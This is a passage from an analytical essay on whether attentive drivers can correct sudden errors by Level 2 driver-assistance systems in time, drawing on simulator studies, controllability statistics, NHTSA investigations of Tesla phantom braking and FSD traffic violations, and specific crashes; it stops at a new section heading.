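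Drivers also respond sooner when they have less space. In a follow-up that Witt and colleagues mention, BMW triggered drifts when the car was close to another object, and drivers responded significantly faster. The clear shoulder in the original experiment may therefore have slowed responses as well as making them safer. To tell whether drivers respond fast enough to make up for the lost space, one would need to know how close the objects were and how hard the car drifted.

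The size of the error probably does not explain the difference. A standard American motorway lane is about 3.7 m wide. If the slowest Phoenix driver's car put no more than a wheel over the line, it must have been accelerating sideways at less than about 1 m/s². The estimate for the Ingolstadt bend is similar or lower, depending on the car's speed.

The kind of error seems more important. In Phoenix, the car suddenly left a steady course. In the bend, the car kept turning, but not sharply enough, so participants had to compare its path with the curve of the road to notice the error. Most of them also had no hand on the wheel to feel what the system was doing. Expectation may have contributed too, because the Phoenix drivers had already seen the car leave its lane before the silent drift.

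The effect of having hands off the wheel is less clear than the test-track result suggests. In Ingolstadt, it slowed drivers by 0.44 s on average. But *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a report by the engineering company fka for the German car industry's association, concludes that hands-free driving did not lengthen the time drivers took to intervene when the system reached its limits. The project compared hands-free systems that monitored drivers' eyes with systems that monitored their hands. Better attention to the road could compensate for the time taken to reach the wheel, but it would not help with a sudden torque, which a hand already on the wheel begins to resist at once.

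Drivers could easily override the system in both Phoenix and Ingolstadt. A small movement of the wheel was enough to steer the BMW back, and the simulated system gave way once the driver had turned the wheel by 5 degrees. A system that resisted harder would leave drivers with less time. One that let go abruptly could make them overcorrect, and Witt and colleagues note that the production version of the hands-free system reduces its steering torque slowly to avoid this.

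### What a test with 20 drivers can establish

Suppose that a share *p* of all drivers can control an error. If researchers pick *n* drivers at random, the probability that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*. When all of them do succeed, the 95% lower bound on controllability is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 successes out of 20, the bound is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. The data are compatible with a controllability of 100%, but also with one driver in seven being unable to cope. Counting only the 18 timed drivers in Phoenix lowers the bound to 85%.

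The RESPONSE 3 Code of Practice, an industry guideline, uses this calculation. As Wiggerich explains, it treats 20 successes in a representative sample of 20 as showing that 85% of drivers can control the situation. Engineers accept this for class C2, although C2 starts at 90%. To show 90% with the same confidence, 29 drivers must all succeed. To show 99%, where C1 starts, 299 must all succeed, and if one fails, 473 drivers are required.

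The table gives the probability that a test ends without a single failure.

| True controllability | All 20 drivers succeed | All 299 drivers succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Practically 0% |
| 95% | 36% | Practically 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 74% |

If one driver in 20 cannot control an error, a test with 20 people will miss the problem more than a third of the time. The larger test can instead overstate the danger, because even if 99.9% of drivers can control the error, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 299 fails. It is also expensive, and researchers would have to repeat it for other speeds, roads and sizes of error. Engineers often rely on expert judgement instead to decide between C1 and C2.

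Testing 20 drivers 15 times each would not solve this problem, because the results would not be independent and only the first error would surprise each driver.

In Wiggerich's test with a stationary target, all 19 people who drove by hand avoided it, which gives a lower bound of 85% on the share of manual drivers who would do so. The sample is too small to rule out that 15% would hit the target, but the result doesn't suggest that they would. Of the 20 drivers using Autopilot, 17 avoided the target, which gives a lower bound of about 66% and fails the Code of Practice's criterion.

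In Ingolstadt, none of the 31 drivers stayed in the lane, so with 95% confidence no more than about 9% of comparable drivers would. If success means staying in the lane, the bend is clearly C3. If success means avoiding the collision, and all 31 drivers did, then with the same confidence at least about 91% of comparable drivers would too, which is enough for C2. For an error with the highest severity and exposure, the experiment could therefore support ASIL D under the first definition of success or ASIL C under the second.

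These bounds also account only for chance in who takes part, not for differences between the test and ordinary driving, such as a clear shoulder, a young sample or a recent practice drift. Even a thousand successes in Phoenix would have shown only that drivers can control that drift under those conditions.

### Rare errors in a large fleet

The number of crashes that a controllability of 99% allows depends on how often the error occurs. Suppose that a system makes one wrong input per million miles, an invented rate, and that each one will end in a crash unless the driver corrects it. Over 2 billion miles, about what Tesla reports for FSD in 2025, there would be 2,000 such errors. If drivers correct 99.9% of them, there are 2 crashes. At 99% there are 20, and at 86%, the lowest figure compatible with a test in which all 20 drivers succeed, there are 280.

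ISO 26262 limits this problem for hardware faults by requiring such faults to be very rare. At an average of 40 mph, 2 billion miles take 50 million hours. A steering system that just met the ASIL D target would have a dangerous random hardware failure about once every two years across the whole fleet. Even if no driver could control such failures, they would cause few crashes. In the example, a system with no fault makes wrong inputs 4,000 times as often as that target allows hardware failures. Safety then depends much more on the driver, and a test with 20 or 30 people gives little evidence of whether one driver in a hundred will fail.

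Cars already sold to customers could supply a much larger sample, though their drivers would face steering errors without a safety driver beside them. ISO 21448 includes monitoring after a system goes on sale, and a large fleet could record 299 corrected steering errors very quickly. To calculate controllability from these records, the manufacturer would have to separate overrides that corrected a real error from needless ones, and establish whether the driver was watching and how much space there was. It would also have to count the errors that did harm, including those where the driver took over just before the impact.

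## Unwanted braking: an unexpected input that drivers usually survive

Level 2 cars sometimes brake hard for no visible reason, which drivers call phantom braking. This wrong input usually comes without warning. The US regulator investigated phantom braking for more than four years and had identified no collisions when it closed the investigation in June 2026. This suggests that surprise alone is not enough to make supervision fail, since phantom braking should then cause many crashes.

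### Two systems that can brake the car

The cruise control in a Level 2 system brakes to hold a set speed and keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. It does this only while engaged, and normally without an alarm. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that monitors for imminent collisions, even when a person is driving manually. When it intervenes, it also warns the driver with a sound and a message. A UN regulation requires AEB to be able to slow the car at a rate of at least 5 m/s².

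Cruise control and emergency braking can both brake for a danger that is not there. If the cruise control slows the car on an empty road, the driver has no reason to think the braking is right. But a false emergency stop comes with a collision warning, which gives the driver good reason to trust it.

### The investigation of 695,000 Teslas

NHTSA opened the investigation, PE22002, in February 2022, after complaints about unexpected braking rose from 99 to 314 in seven weeks. It was a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a US defect investigation, and covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. By the time the investigation closed on 29 June 2026, NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints. Combining these with Tesla's records and removing duplicates gave a total of about 25,900 incidents, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

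In a typical complaint, a car travelling at motorway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers described a sunny day with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead in their lane. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or steer out of their lanes.

These figures cover a wide range of braking. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a gentle deceleration of 1.5 m/s², while losing 20 mph in one second is about 9 m/s², close to the most that tyres can manage on a dry road. In some of the incidents, the car may therefore have braked as hard as in an emergency stop, but for a much shorter time.

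NHTSA closed the case because it saw a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the distance to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. Complaints had also become rare, with 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had issued two software updates in early 2022 to address the problem, though the agency noticed that complaints rose and fell with publicity. The agency said that closing the case does not rule out a safety defect and that it may act again.

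No collisions were reported among the 25,900 incidents. If these were a random sample of phantom braking, the chance that an incident leads to a collision would be below about 1 in 8,600, with 95% confidence. But the sample is not random, because it depends on what owners chose to report. A driver hit from behind might blame the other driver and never mention the braking. Even so, if phantom braking of this kind often caused crashes, some should have appeared among so many reports.

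The result applies to cruise control, not to automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) still included unnecessary emergency braking in the alleged defect, but by the time the agency closed the case, it had defined the defect as separate from AEB.

Some drivers describe worse events than the typical complaint. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a Tesla owner recalled his car slamming on the brakes on an interstate in perfect weather. He said it dropped from 80 mph to about 40 almost instantly and was nearly hit from behind. The speeds are from memory, and he thought automatic emergency braking was the cause, so this may not be the kind of event that PE22002 assessed.

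### What happens to the gap behind

When a car brakes for no reason on a clear road, the main danger is that the vehicle behind runs into it. Suppose the car slows by Δ*v*, and the following driver brakes in exactly the same way *t* seconds later. The following car loses each bit of speed *t* seconds after the car in front, so the gap shrinks by Δ*v* × *t*, however hard the two cars brake.

If a car slows by 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and the driver behind responds after 1.5 s, the slow end of the usual range for surprised drivers, the gap shrinks by about 13 m. At 70 mph, a car following at the commonly recommended two seconds has a gap of 63 m, and one following at one second has 31 m, so both have plenty of room. A tailgater half a second behind has 16 m and would end up about 2 m from the car in front.

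The table gives the loss for larger slowdowns from 70 mph, and for a following driver who takes a second longer.

| Slowdown from 70 mph | Gap lost, response after 1.5 s | Gap lost, response after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| By 10 mph | 7 m | 11 m |
| By 20 mph | 13 m | 22 m |
| By 40 mph | 27 m | 45 m |
| To a stop | 47 m | 78 m |

If the car in front stops completely, the following driver needs a gap at least as long, in seconds, as their response time, so a two-second gap is too short for a driver who takes 2.5 s to respond. If the car in front only slows by 20 mph, the same driver needs a gap of 0.7 s.

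The calculation underestimates how much the gap shrinks when the following vehicle is heavy, because heavy vehicles cannot always brake as hard as a car. If the car slows by 20 mph at 6 m/s² and a lorry behind can manage only 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by 20 m instead of 13 m, which still leaves room if the lorry was following one second behind.

In a queue of traffic, each driver has to respond to the car in front, and if they all take 1.5 s, each driver's gap shrinks by about 13 m. A driver further back who follows too closely can therefore crash even if the driver directly behind the Tesla copes easily.

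### Emergency braking in the Ingolstadt simulator

Besides the bend, the simulator study in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* included a false emergency stop. A vehicle ahead moved into a left-turn lane and slowed down. As the participant's car was about to pass on the right, the AEB wrongly detected that vehicle as an obstacle in the car's path. A warning sounded, a message appeared and the car braked at 5 m/s² or more until it stopped. A lorry was visible behind in the mirror, and participants had driven past it earlier so that they would know it was there.

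The drivers had to press the accelerator to cancel the braking. Only seven of the 32 did so before the car stopped. Of the other 25, nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, nine did not move their foot, and seven pressed the brake.

Half the participants had experience of driver assistance and had read an information sheet, based on Volkswagen's and Tesla's manuals, on how to override the system. The experience and the sheet did not seem to help. Two of these 16 participants overrode the braking, compared with five of the 16 who had neither. The difference may be due to chance.

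A car braking at 5 m/s² from 100 km/h, the system's target speed, takes 5.6 s to stop, so time was not the main obstacle. The seven who succeeded took an average of 0.8 s to start moving their foot and another 1.1 s to press the pedal, whereas drivers usually reach the brake in 0.3 s or less. Five of the seven hesitated, and in the most extreme case a participant's foot moved back and forth between the pedals.

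Drivers spend years learning to brake or steer away from danger, and almost never have to accelerate when a collision warning sounds. Accelerating could also be disastrous if the warning is genuine. Participants had just seen another vehicle slow down ahead of them, which gave them some reason to believe the warning, so leaving the brakes on was a reasonable mistake. The researchers recommend that drivers practise accelerating in this situation, and 27 of the 32 participants thought that driving schools should teach it.

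Overriding the braking would have been worthwhile even after some hesitation. After 1.9 s, the average for the seven, a car braking at 5 m/s² has slowed by about 34 km/h. If the lorry's driver brakes equally hard but 1.5 s later, the gap shrinks by about 14 m, compared with 42 m if nobody overrides and the car brakes from 100 km/h to a stop.

### Why the simulator does not contradict PE22002

The drivers in NHTSA's complaints typically pressed the accelerator, while most of those in the Ingolstadt simulator did not. This may be because the simulator drivers had to act against a warning. In the complaints, the car slowed under cruise control without an alarm and the road ahead looked empty, so pressing the accelerator was the ordinary way to regain speed.

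Experience may also have helped the Tesla owners. One participant in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) says he nearly always keeps a foot on the accelerator so that he can quickly override sudden braking. This probably saves most of the time that the simulator participants spent finding the right pedal. But a driver who presses the pedal out of habit may cancel necessary braking. Another participant in the study says the system braked for the car in front faster than he could have.

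The two sources also measure different things. The Ingolstadt researchers counted drivers who overrode the braking, while NHTSA looked for collisions. A driver who fails to override the braking may still not be hit, especially if the car slows by only 20 mph. So PE22002 does not show that drivers can reliably correct unwanted braking. The absence of collisions is partly due to the drivers behind, and nobody has measured how much they contributed.

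### The Bay Bridge pile-up

On 24 November 2022 a Tesla changed lanes and braked on the San Francisco Bay Bridge, causing an eight-vehicle crash that injured nine people, including a two-year-old. The Intercept (2023) obtained the footage and the police report. The driver told police that he was using Full Self-Driving when the left indicator and brakes came on and the car moved into the left lane, slowing to a stop in another vehicle's path.

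This collision was outside the scope of PE22002, which covered only the Model 3 and Model Y. *NHTSA Probing Tesla For Two More Driver Assistance System-Related Crashes* (Nedelea, 2022) reports that the car was a 2021 Model S. NHTSA sent a special crash investigation team to examine the collision separately. It also differed from the events in PE22002, in which the cars stayed in their lanes.

It is also unclear whether the system braked. KTVU's *Surveillance video shows moment Tesla S brakes on Bay Bridge* reports that the police officer could not determine whether the software was operating. McFarland's *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals* reports that, according to federal data released later, driver assistance had been engaged within 30 seconds of the crash and the car had slowed to 7 mph. As in the New Jersey crash, the driver may have taken over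 before the impact.

Suppose the Tesla driver's account is right. He said the car was travelling at 55 mph before it slowed, according to Popular Science's *Tesla driver blames self-driving mode for eight-car pileup*. Slowing from 55 to 7 mph shrinks the gap to the car behind by 32 m if the following driver brakes equally hard 1.5 s later. In the Tesla's original lane, a car 1.5 s behind would have had a 37 m gap and just avoided a collision. But the Tesla moved in front of a driver who had not chosen the distance between them. If it cut in 15 m ahead while slowing like this, that driver could not have avoided a crash by braking after 1.5 s. The 15 m figure is hypothetical, but it illustrates how a lane change can remove the space a following driver needs to brake in time.

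The Tesla's driver probably had time to press the accelerator, because even braking at 8 m/s², the car would have taken 2.7 s to slow from 55 to 7 mph. The Ingolstadt results suggest that he might still not have pressed it, particularly if he thought the car was braking for something he had not seen. The crash is therefore a plausible example of harm from unwanted braking, but a poor example of an error that left the driver too little time to respond.

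Two later crashes, in October 2025, involved 2020 Model 3s that stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Vehicles hit them from behind, killing both Tesla drivers. Tesla's reports to NHTSA list driver assistance as engaged in each case, according to HotNews.ro's *Mașini Tesla puse pe autopilot s-au oprit în mijlocul autostrăzii în SUA*. PE22002 did not cover these cars either, because of their model year. In Florida, two lorries were approaching the stopped Tesla in the centre lane, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025). One changed lanes in time, and the other swerved but struck the car. The police did not know why the Tesla had stopped. Either Tesla driver could have been taken ill, so neither crash establishes that the system braked wrongly.

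### Why these errors were tolerable

The direction of the error mattered most. A car that brakes in its own lane uses up the space behind it, which at 70 mph is usually tens of metres, whereas the car in the earlier steering example had 0.8 m on each side. The braking in PE22002 was also limited, ending after a loss of 10 to 20 mph. If it had continued to a stop on a busy motorway, many following drivers would have had too little room.

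The driver behind was a second safeguard, usually driving by hand and able to see the car slowing. A tailgater, a distracted driver or someone on ice would have been less able to respond, and neither Tesla nor its customer can choose who is behind. When a car crosses the centre line instead, the oncoming driver can also help, but has less time to react because the cars approach each other at their combined speed.

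A late correction also still helps when the error is unwanted braking. Surprise can delay a driver's response to either a braking or a steering error by three seconds. A driver who presses the accelerator after three seconds of unwanted braking still ends the slowdown, and the car is still in its lane. A steering error that accelerates the car sideways at 1 m/s² moves it 4.5 m in that time, to the far side of the oncoming lane.

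## Red lights and wrong lanes: the US investigation of Tesla's system

Unwanted braking usually leaves a car in its own lane, but other errors can send it into a junction on red or into a lane of oncoming traffic. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into these errors in Teslas. It covers every Tesla equipped with FSD (Supervised) or its earlier beta version, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA is examining whether drivers have enough time to correct the errors, so the case bears directly on premise 3, the claim that even an attentive driver sometimes needs more time than the error leaves.

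### The reported incidents

When NHTSA opened the case, it had reports of 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Drivers had submitted 44 of the reports as complaints. The rest came from the media and from a federal order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. Only three of the complaints involved a crash. In the other 41, the driver may have corrected the error in time or may have been lucky that the road was clear, so the lack of a crash doesn't by itself show that supervision works.

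Eighteen complaints and one other report allege that a Tesla at a junction did not stay stopped for a red light, did not stop fully, or showed the wrong signal on its screen. In six crash reports, the car drove into the junction on red and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely before driving in. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the error might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

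In another group of 22 reports, including two crash reports, the car entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. In a group of 11 reports, the car went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some reports belong to more than one group.

These errors leave drivers very different amounts of time to respond. A car that sets off on red starts from rest, and in the earlier example the driver had 2.4 s to brake before the car reached crossing traffic. Wrong turns also tend to be slow. If a car is turning at 15 mph and the driver brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 s, it stops within 14 m, so a collision is likely only if another vehicle is already close. Crossing a double yellow line at speed is much harder to correct. Even if the car accelerates sideways at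 only 1 m/s², the driver has about 1.1 s to start correcting if it is to stay in its lane. NHTSA noted that some of the lane changes into oncoming traffic appeared to give the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene.

NHTSA therefore asks whether unexpected inputs within FSD's control authority "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning that the car can complete a mistaken manoeuvre before the driver can intervene.

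The investigation also extends to railway crossings. Senators Markey and Blumenthal had asked NHTSA to formally investigate FSD's behaviour there a week before the investigation opened. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2025) describes a Tesla in Ohio that drove through a crossing arm near an oncoming train, although the signals had been flashing for several seconds. An error like this can kill many people at once. But an attentive driver can see the signals too, so the error is weaker evidence for premise 3 than a swerve on a clear road.

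By December the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. A news report on the website of FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group, understates the increase by comparing the 62 complaints with the 58 incidents in October, a figure that also included crash and media reports. Publicity about the investigation may explain part of the rise.

The crash reports may be incomplete. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. A count on any given date could therefore miss recent crashes.

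### What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide

On 3 December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter with 11 requests. For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline from 30 s before the first traffic violation to the end of the incident. It also asked how long before the violation the car first alerted the driver, and whether Tesla thinks an attentive driver could have intervened adequately.

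The items in these requests correspond closely to the four premises of the argument.

| What Tesla must provide | Premise it tests | Result that would support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The movement the system planned, and the driver's steering and pedal inputs | 1. The system can command a dangerous manoeuvre | The system planned the movement and the driver did not cause it |
| When the error and the crash began, and the car's speed | 2. The time available can be short | The driver had only a second or so in which to begin a correction |
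| The system's assessment of the driver's attention, whether it detected hands on the wheel, and the driver's inputs | 3. An attentive driver can need longer than that | The driver was watching but began to correct too late |
| Alerts and displays of the planned movement, with their timing | 4. No warning or display closes the gap | The car gave no useful indication, or gave it too late |

The weak claim is that a Level 2 system can make an error which a watching driver cannot correct in time. To establish it, all four results would have to come from the same crash. If the logs showed that every driver who crashed had been looking away, the crashes would not support premise 3, but they would not refute it either, because an attentive driver might also have failed to correct the error in time.

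The time between the alert and the violation is an imperfect measure of the time the driver has to prevent harm, because a car may not cause harm at the moment it breaks a traffic law. If a car sets off on red at 2 m/s² with the stop line 1 m ahead, it breaks the law after 1 s, but if the crossing traffic is 8 m away, the driver has another 1.4 s to start braking. If a car drifts sideways with an acceleration of 1 m/s², it might cross the centre line after 1.3 s. With an oncoming car alongside and a gap of 1.6 m, the driver must begin a correction of 3 m/s² within about 1.5 s of the start of the drift, only 0.2 s after the violation. An interval between alert and violation that is long enough at the junction could therefore be too short on the open road.

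Tesla's view of what an attentive driver could have done will depend on the response time it assumes. If it uses an average, it may classify an error as correctable even though a quarter of attentive drivers would respond too late. NHTSA also asks for any tests or studies of how drivers respond to these errors. These could show whether Tesla has measured response times or only estimated them.

The agency asks for the timelines only for crashes, but it also asks for logs and video of the other incidents. Crash records alone cannot show how often drivers prevent a crash. With records of the near misses, investigators could compare drivers who corrected an error in time with those who did not, and see whether they differed in attention or only in how much space they had.

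Two other requests are relevant to what drivers expect of the system. Tesla must report how many days and miles each driver had used FSD, and how consistently the system obeys the traffic rules in question. If experienced users tend to respond later, that would support the idea that long periods without errors make an error harder to recognise. The comparison would need care, because experienced users may also use FSD on more difficult roads.

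### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records the company's first request for more time. Tesla had searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation, and employees still had to check 8,313 results by hand, at about 300 a day. After that, it expected to process ten incidents a week, a pace at which the 80 reports in NHTSA's December letter alone would take eight weeks. Tesla also objected that answering three large requests from the agency in short succession was "unduly burdensome". NHTSA moved the deadline for ten of the 11 requests to 23 February.

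NHTSA granted Tesla more extensions. In February it gave the company until 9 March to supply vehicle logs and video. In early March it postponed the deadline for Tesla's tests and design changes to 13 April and agreed to limit these to FSD (Supervised).

On 20 March, NHTSA granted Tesla an extension that let it submit the crash timelines in stages. Tesla was to provide agreed data first, then written narratives for incidents where those data were unavailable, and any remaining narratives by 17 April. Narratives are a poor substitute for logs here because, unless they are based on recorded times, they cannot establish whether a driver had 0.8 s or 1.8 s to respond to a sudden swerve.

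The memo of 20 March seems to be the latest public document on Tesla's answers. NHTSA does not appear to have published the answers, closed the case, upgraded it to an engineering analysis (the next stage of a defect investigation) or announced a recall as a result. PE25012 is separate from the agency's investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which became an engineering analysis in March 2026, according to Digital Trends.

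The public may never see the most useful answers. In the poor-visibility case, Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response, and according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), no public version is available. If NHTSA treats the PE25012 timelines the same way, outsiders will have to rely on the agency's conclusions.

### Two drivers who said the car was at fault

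On 26 February 2025 a Model 3 left a two-lane road in Toney, Alabama. Carscoops (2025) describes video from the car's cameras in which everything looks normal for 31 seconds. Just as an oncoming car passes, the Tesla turns hard left, crosses the opposing lane, hits a tree and rolls over.

The driver told Electrek that he used FSD regularly and had been watching the road. Futurism quotes him as saying that the wheel "started turning rapidly" and that he "did not have any time to react". He needed seven stitches in his chin.

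His account is physically plausible. In the earlier table, a sideways error of 3 m/s² carries the car 4.84 m if the driver responds after 1.27 s, which takes it across a 3.5 m oncoming lane and half a metre beyond. An attentive driver with a normal reaction time could therefore still leave the road. Electrek also reports that Tesla told FSD users in a post that they just have to "lean back and watch the road". A driver who follows this advice may need about 0.3 s to get a hand back on the wheel, during which the car keeps moving sideways.

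However, no investigator appears to have published findings on the crash. The video's outside view is consistent with FSD steering left, but also with the driver pulling the wheel, perhaps by accident, and failing to recover. Only a record of the system's commands and the force on the steering wheel could show which happened. Without that record, the Toney crash is a good example of what the argument describes, but there is no proof that it happened that way.

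The second crash shows how many questions a partial log can leave unanswered. On 18 August 2025 a Cybertruck carrying its driver and an infant hit a concrete barrier where a Houston freeway divides at an overpass. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Fights $1M Crash Lawsuit* (2026), the driver's lawsuit alleges that the car headed straight for the barrier when it should have followed a curve, and that the steering was "unresponsive".

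Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the logs show she disengaged the system four seconds before impact. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* argues that the video is more concerning than this reply suggests. A disengagement does not clear the system of blame, because the system may have created the danger before she took over. A driver who sees the car heading for a barrier is likely to disengage the system by steering or braking.

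But the four seconds matter for premise 3, because they may have left the driver enough time to stop. Suppose the car travelled at a constant 60 mph until impact. When she disengaged FSD, it was 107 m from the barrier and needed 60 m to stop at 6 m/s², so she could have waited another 1.8 s before braking. If Musk's figure is right, the crash is therefore a poor example of an error that left too little time, even if FSD did steer badly. If the steering really was unresponsive, the crash involved a different defect, because the car did not respond to an override. Records of steering force and wheel movement could test this, but Musk's statement covers only the disengagement.

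### The house in Katy

On 19 June 2026 a Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that self-driving was on. NTSB identifies the system as FSD, although some reports called it Autopilot. This is the Texas crash mentioned earlier as an example of an unwise override.

Before NTSB reported its first findings, Tesla's head of AI software wrote on X that the car was travelling at 73 mph and the driver had overridden the system, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). NTSB confirmed the override on 15 July. Its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) cites electronic data from the car, and the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator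 all the way down.

The driver's statement may have been sincere. He had engaged FSD, and the car then accelerated towards a house. But he left out the most important fact, that he was pressing the accelerator. Without the electronic data, an investigator might have concluded from his statement and doorbell footage of a speeding Tesla that FSD had caused the crash.

The finding is preliminary, and NTSB has not determined the probable cause. The position of the pedal does not show why the driver pressed it. He might have mistaken it for the brake or been reacting to something the car did. The data NTSB has reported make it very unlikely that FSD chose the speed, but they do not rule out other contributing causes.

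Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* describes NHTSA's rejection of a petition that attributed sudden acceleration in Teslas to an electronic flaw. The agency concluded that the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal. It had rejected a similar petition in 2021 after finding that pedal errors had caused the incidents for which data existed.

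These cases give more reason to doubt a driver who says the car accelerated by itself than to doubt the Toney driver, who described the steering wheel turning. Pressing the wrong pedal feels much like pressing the right one, but a driver can usually see and feel the steering wheel move. People can still pull on a wheel without realising it, so his account needs checking too.

### What complaints, video and logs can prove

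VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11718949* reproduces a complaint from the owner of a Model Y in California, who wrote that FSD disengaged in January 2026 about a second before the car steered into a concrete divider. If that is accurate, the driver almost certainly had too little time to react. But grabbing the wheel also disengages FSD, and a frightened driver might not know whether they grabbed it before or after the system disengaged. The owner offered the car's data for inspection, which could settle the order of events.

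Another complaint, copied in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11690899* (2025), describes a Model Y that suddenly turned right from the middle lane towards a freeway on-ramp and had a collision that injured one person. The complaint is a reason to investigate whether FSD makes such turns, but it does not establish how long the driver had to respond. Neither complaint is among the 62 that NHTSA listed in December.

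Several complaints can be much stronger evidence than one if they agree on a detail that the drivers had no reason to invent. Pedal errors and faulty memories should be spread over many junctions, so when several incidents happen at one junction in Joppa, the more likely explanation is a problem with how the system handles that junction. This is good evidence for premise 1, though it does not show whether the drivers could have intervened.

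Video is better for measuring time. At 30 frames per second, it can show when a swerve began to within a few hundredths of a second, as well as the colour of a traffic light and the space beside the car. This may be enough to estimate how long the driver had to respond. An outside camera does not show whether the driver or the system turned the wheel, or where the driver was looking, though a cabin camera might.

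Logs can separate the system's commands from the driver's actions if they record both, but a summary of the logs may not be enough. In the federal crash data, "Verified Engaged" means that Tesla has confirmed from the car's own data that driver assistance was active. Electrek found this label on a report of a fatal crash in which a Model 3 was travelling at 104 mph on a road classed as a street. The label covers the whole 30 s before impact, so it does not show whether the system or the driver chose that speed. A crash could still qualify for the label even if the driver had overridden FSD, as in Katy.

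A second entry concerns a Model 3 that ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirm its driver assistance was engaged at the time. Even if the system was in control at the sign, investigators would need to know whether the car had begun to slow, because braking would have misled a watching driver, as in the earlier red-light example.

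A log of the driver's attention also has limits. It records how the system classified the driver, and drivers in the Autopilot investigation had crashed while passing the car's checks. It cannot record what the driver understood. Suppose it shows that the driver looked at the road for three seconds during an error and steered only at the end. The driver may say there was no time to react, and Tesla may reply that there were three seconds. Both could be right, because the driver must recognise that the manoeuvre is wrong before reacting to it.

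Investigators could therefore use video and logs together to establish that an attentive driver responded too late. Testing whether other attentive drivers would have done better requires an experiment in which many people face the same error.

### Tesla's crash rate

As part of its defence, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to the news report on FIPA's website. These warnings may make drivers more attentive, but they do not give drivers more time to react once the car has swerved.

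The company also argues that supervised driving is safer overall, citing the 40 to 69% reduction in major collisions mentioned earlier. If FSD caused that reduction, it would prevent far more harm than the incidents in PE25012 have involved so far, which would be a strong reason not to ban it.

But Tesla's comparison does not control for driving conditions, and drivers choose when to use FSD. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 90 of every 100 miles are easy, with one collision per million miles, and ten are hard, with five per million. Suppose also that FSD is as safe as a human in both conditions, but drivers use it for 50 of the easy miles and none of the hard ones.

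FSD then has one collision per million miles. The manual miles, 40 easy and ten hard, average 1.8. FSD appears to reduce collisions by 44%, which is within the range Tesla reports, even though it prevents none. Choosing when to use FSD could therefore produce a reduction of that size. The real difference in conditions could be smaller, so this does not show that Tesla's reduction is an illusion.

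The comparison also depends on which collisions are attributed to FSD. If a driver disengages the system four seconds before impact, as Musk says happened in Houston, a rule that counts only collisions with FSD active at impact would attribute the crash to manual driving. A rule that counts collisions with FSD active at any point in the last 30 seconds would attribute it to FSD. The first rule can leave out the crashes at issue here, in which a driver tries to correct the system's error too late, while the second can count a driver's own mistake as FSD's, as it might in a case like Katy.

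Even if FSD halved the number of major collisions over some distance, from 100 to 50, that total would not show how many of the 50 began with a swerve that no driver could have corrected. It only limits how many collisions such errors could have caused. If Tesla's figures are right, uncorrectable errors cause at most 31 to 60% as many major collisions per mile as manual driving does, depending on the class of road. That limit is too high to show that such errors are rare.

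A particular error is also worth fixing even when the average crash rate is low. Tesla acted on the problem at the Joppa junction, and if that stopped cars from running the red light there, the change was worthwhile whatever the crash rate was elsewhere.

Tesla could use fleet data to answer NHTSA's question if it analysed each kind of error separately. Suppose its records contained 500 cases in which FSD moved towards an occupied oncoming lane while the driver was watching, and drivers prevented a collision in 480 of them. Controllability for that error would be 96%, and investigators could examine the other 20 cases to see how much time each driver had. These numbers are invented, but Tesla could calculate the real ones from the kind of logs, video and mileage data that NHTSA has requested.

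## What warnings, displays and attention checks can restore

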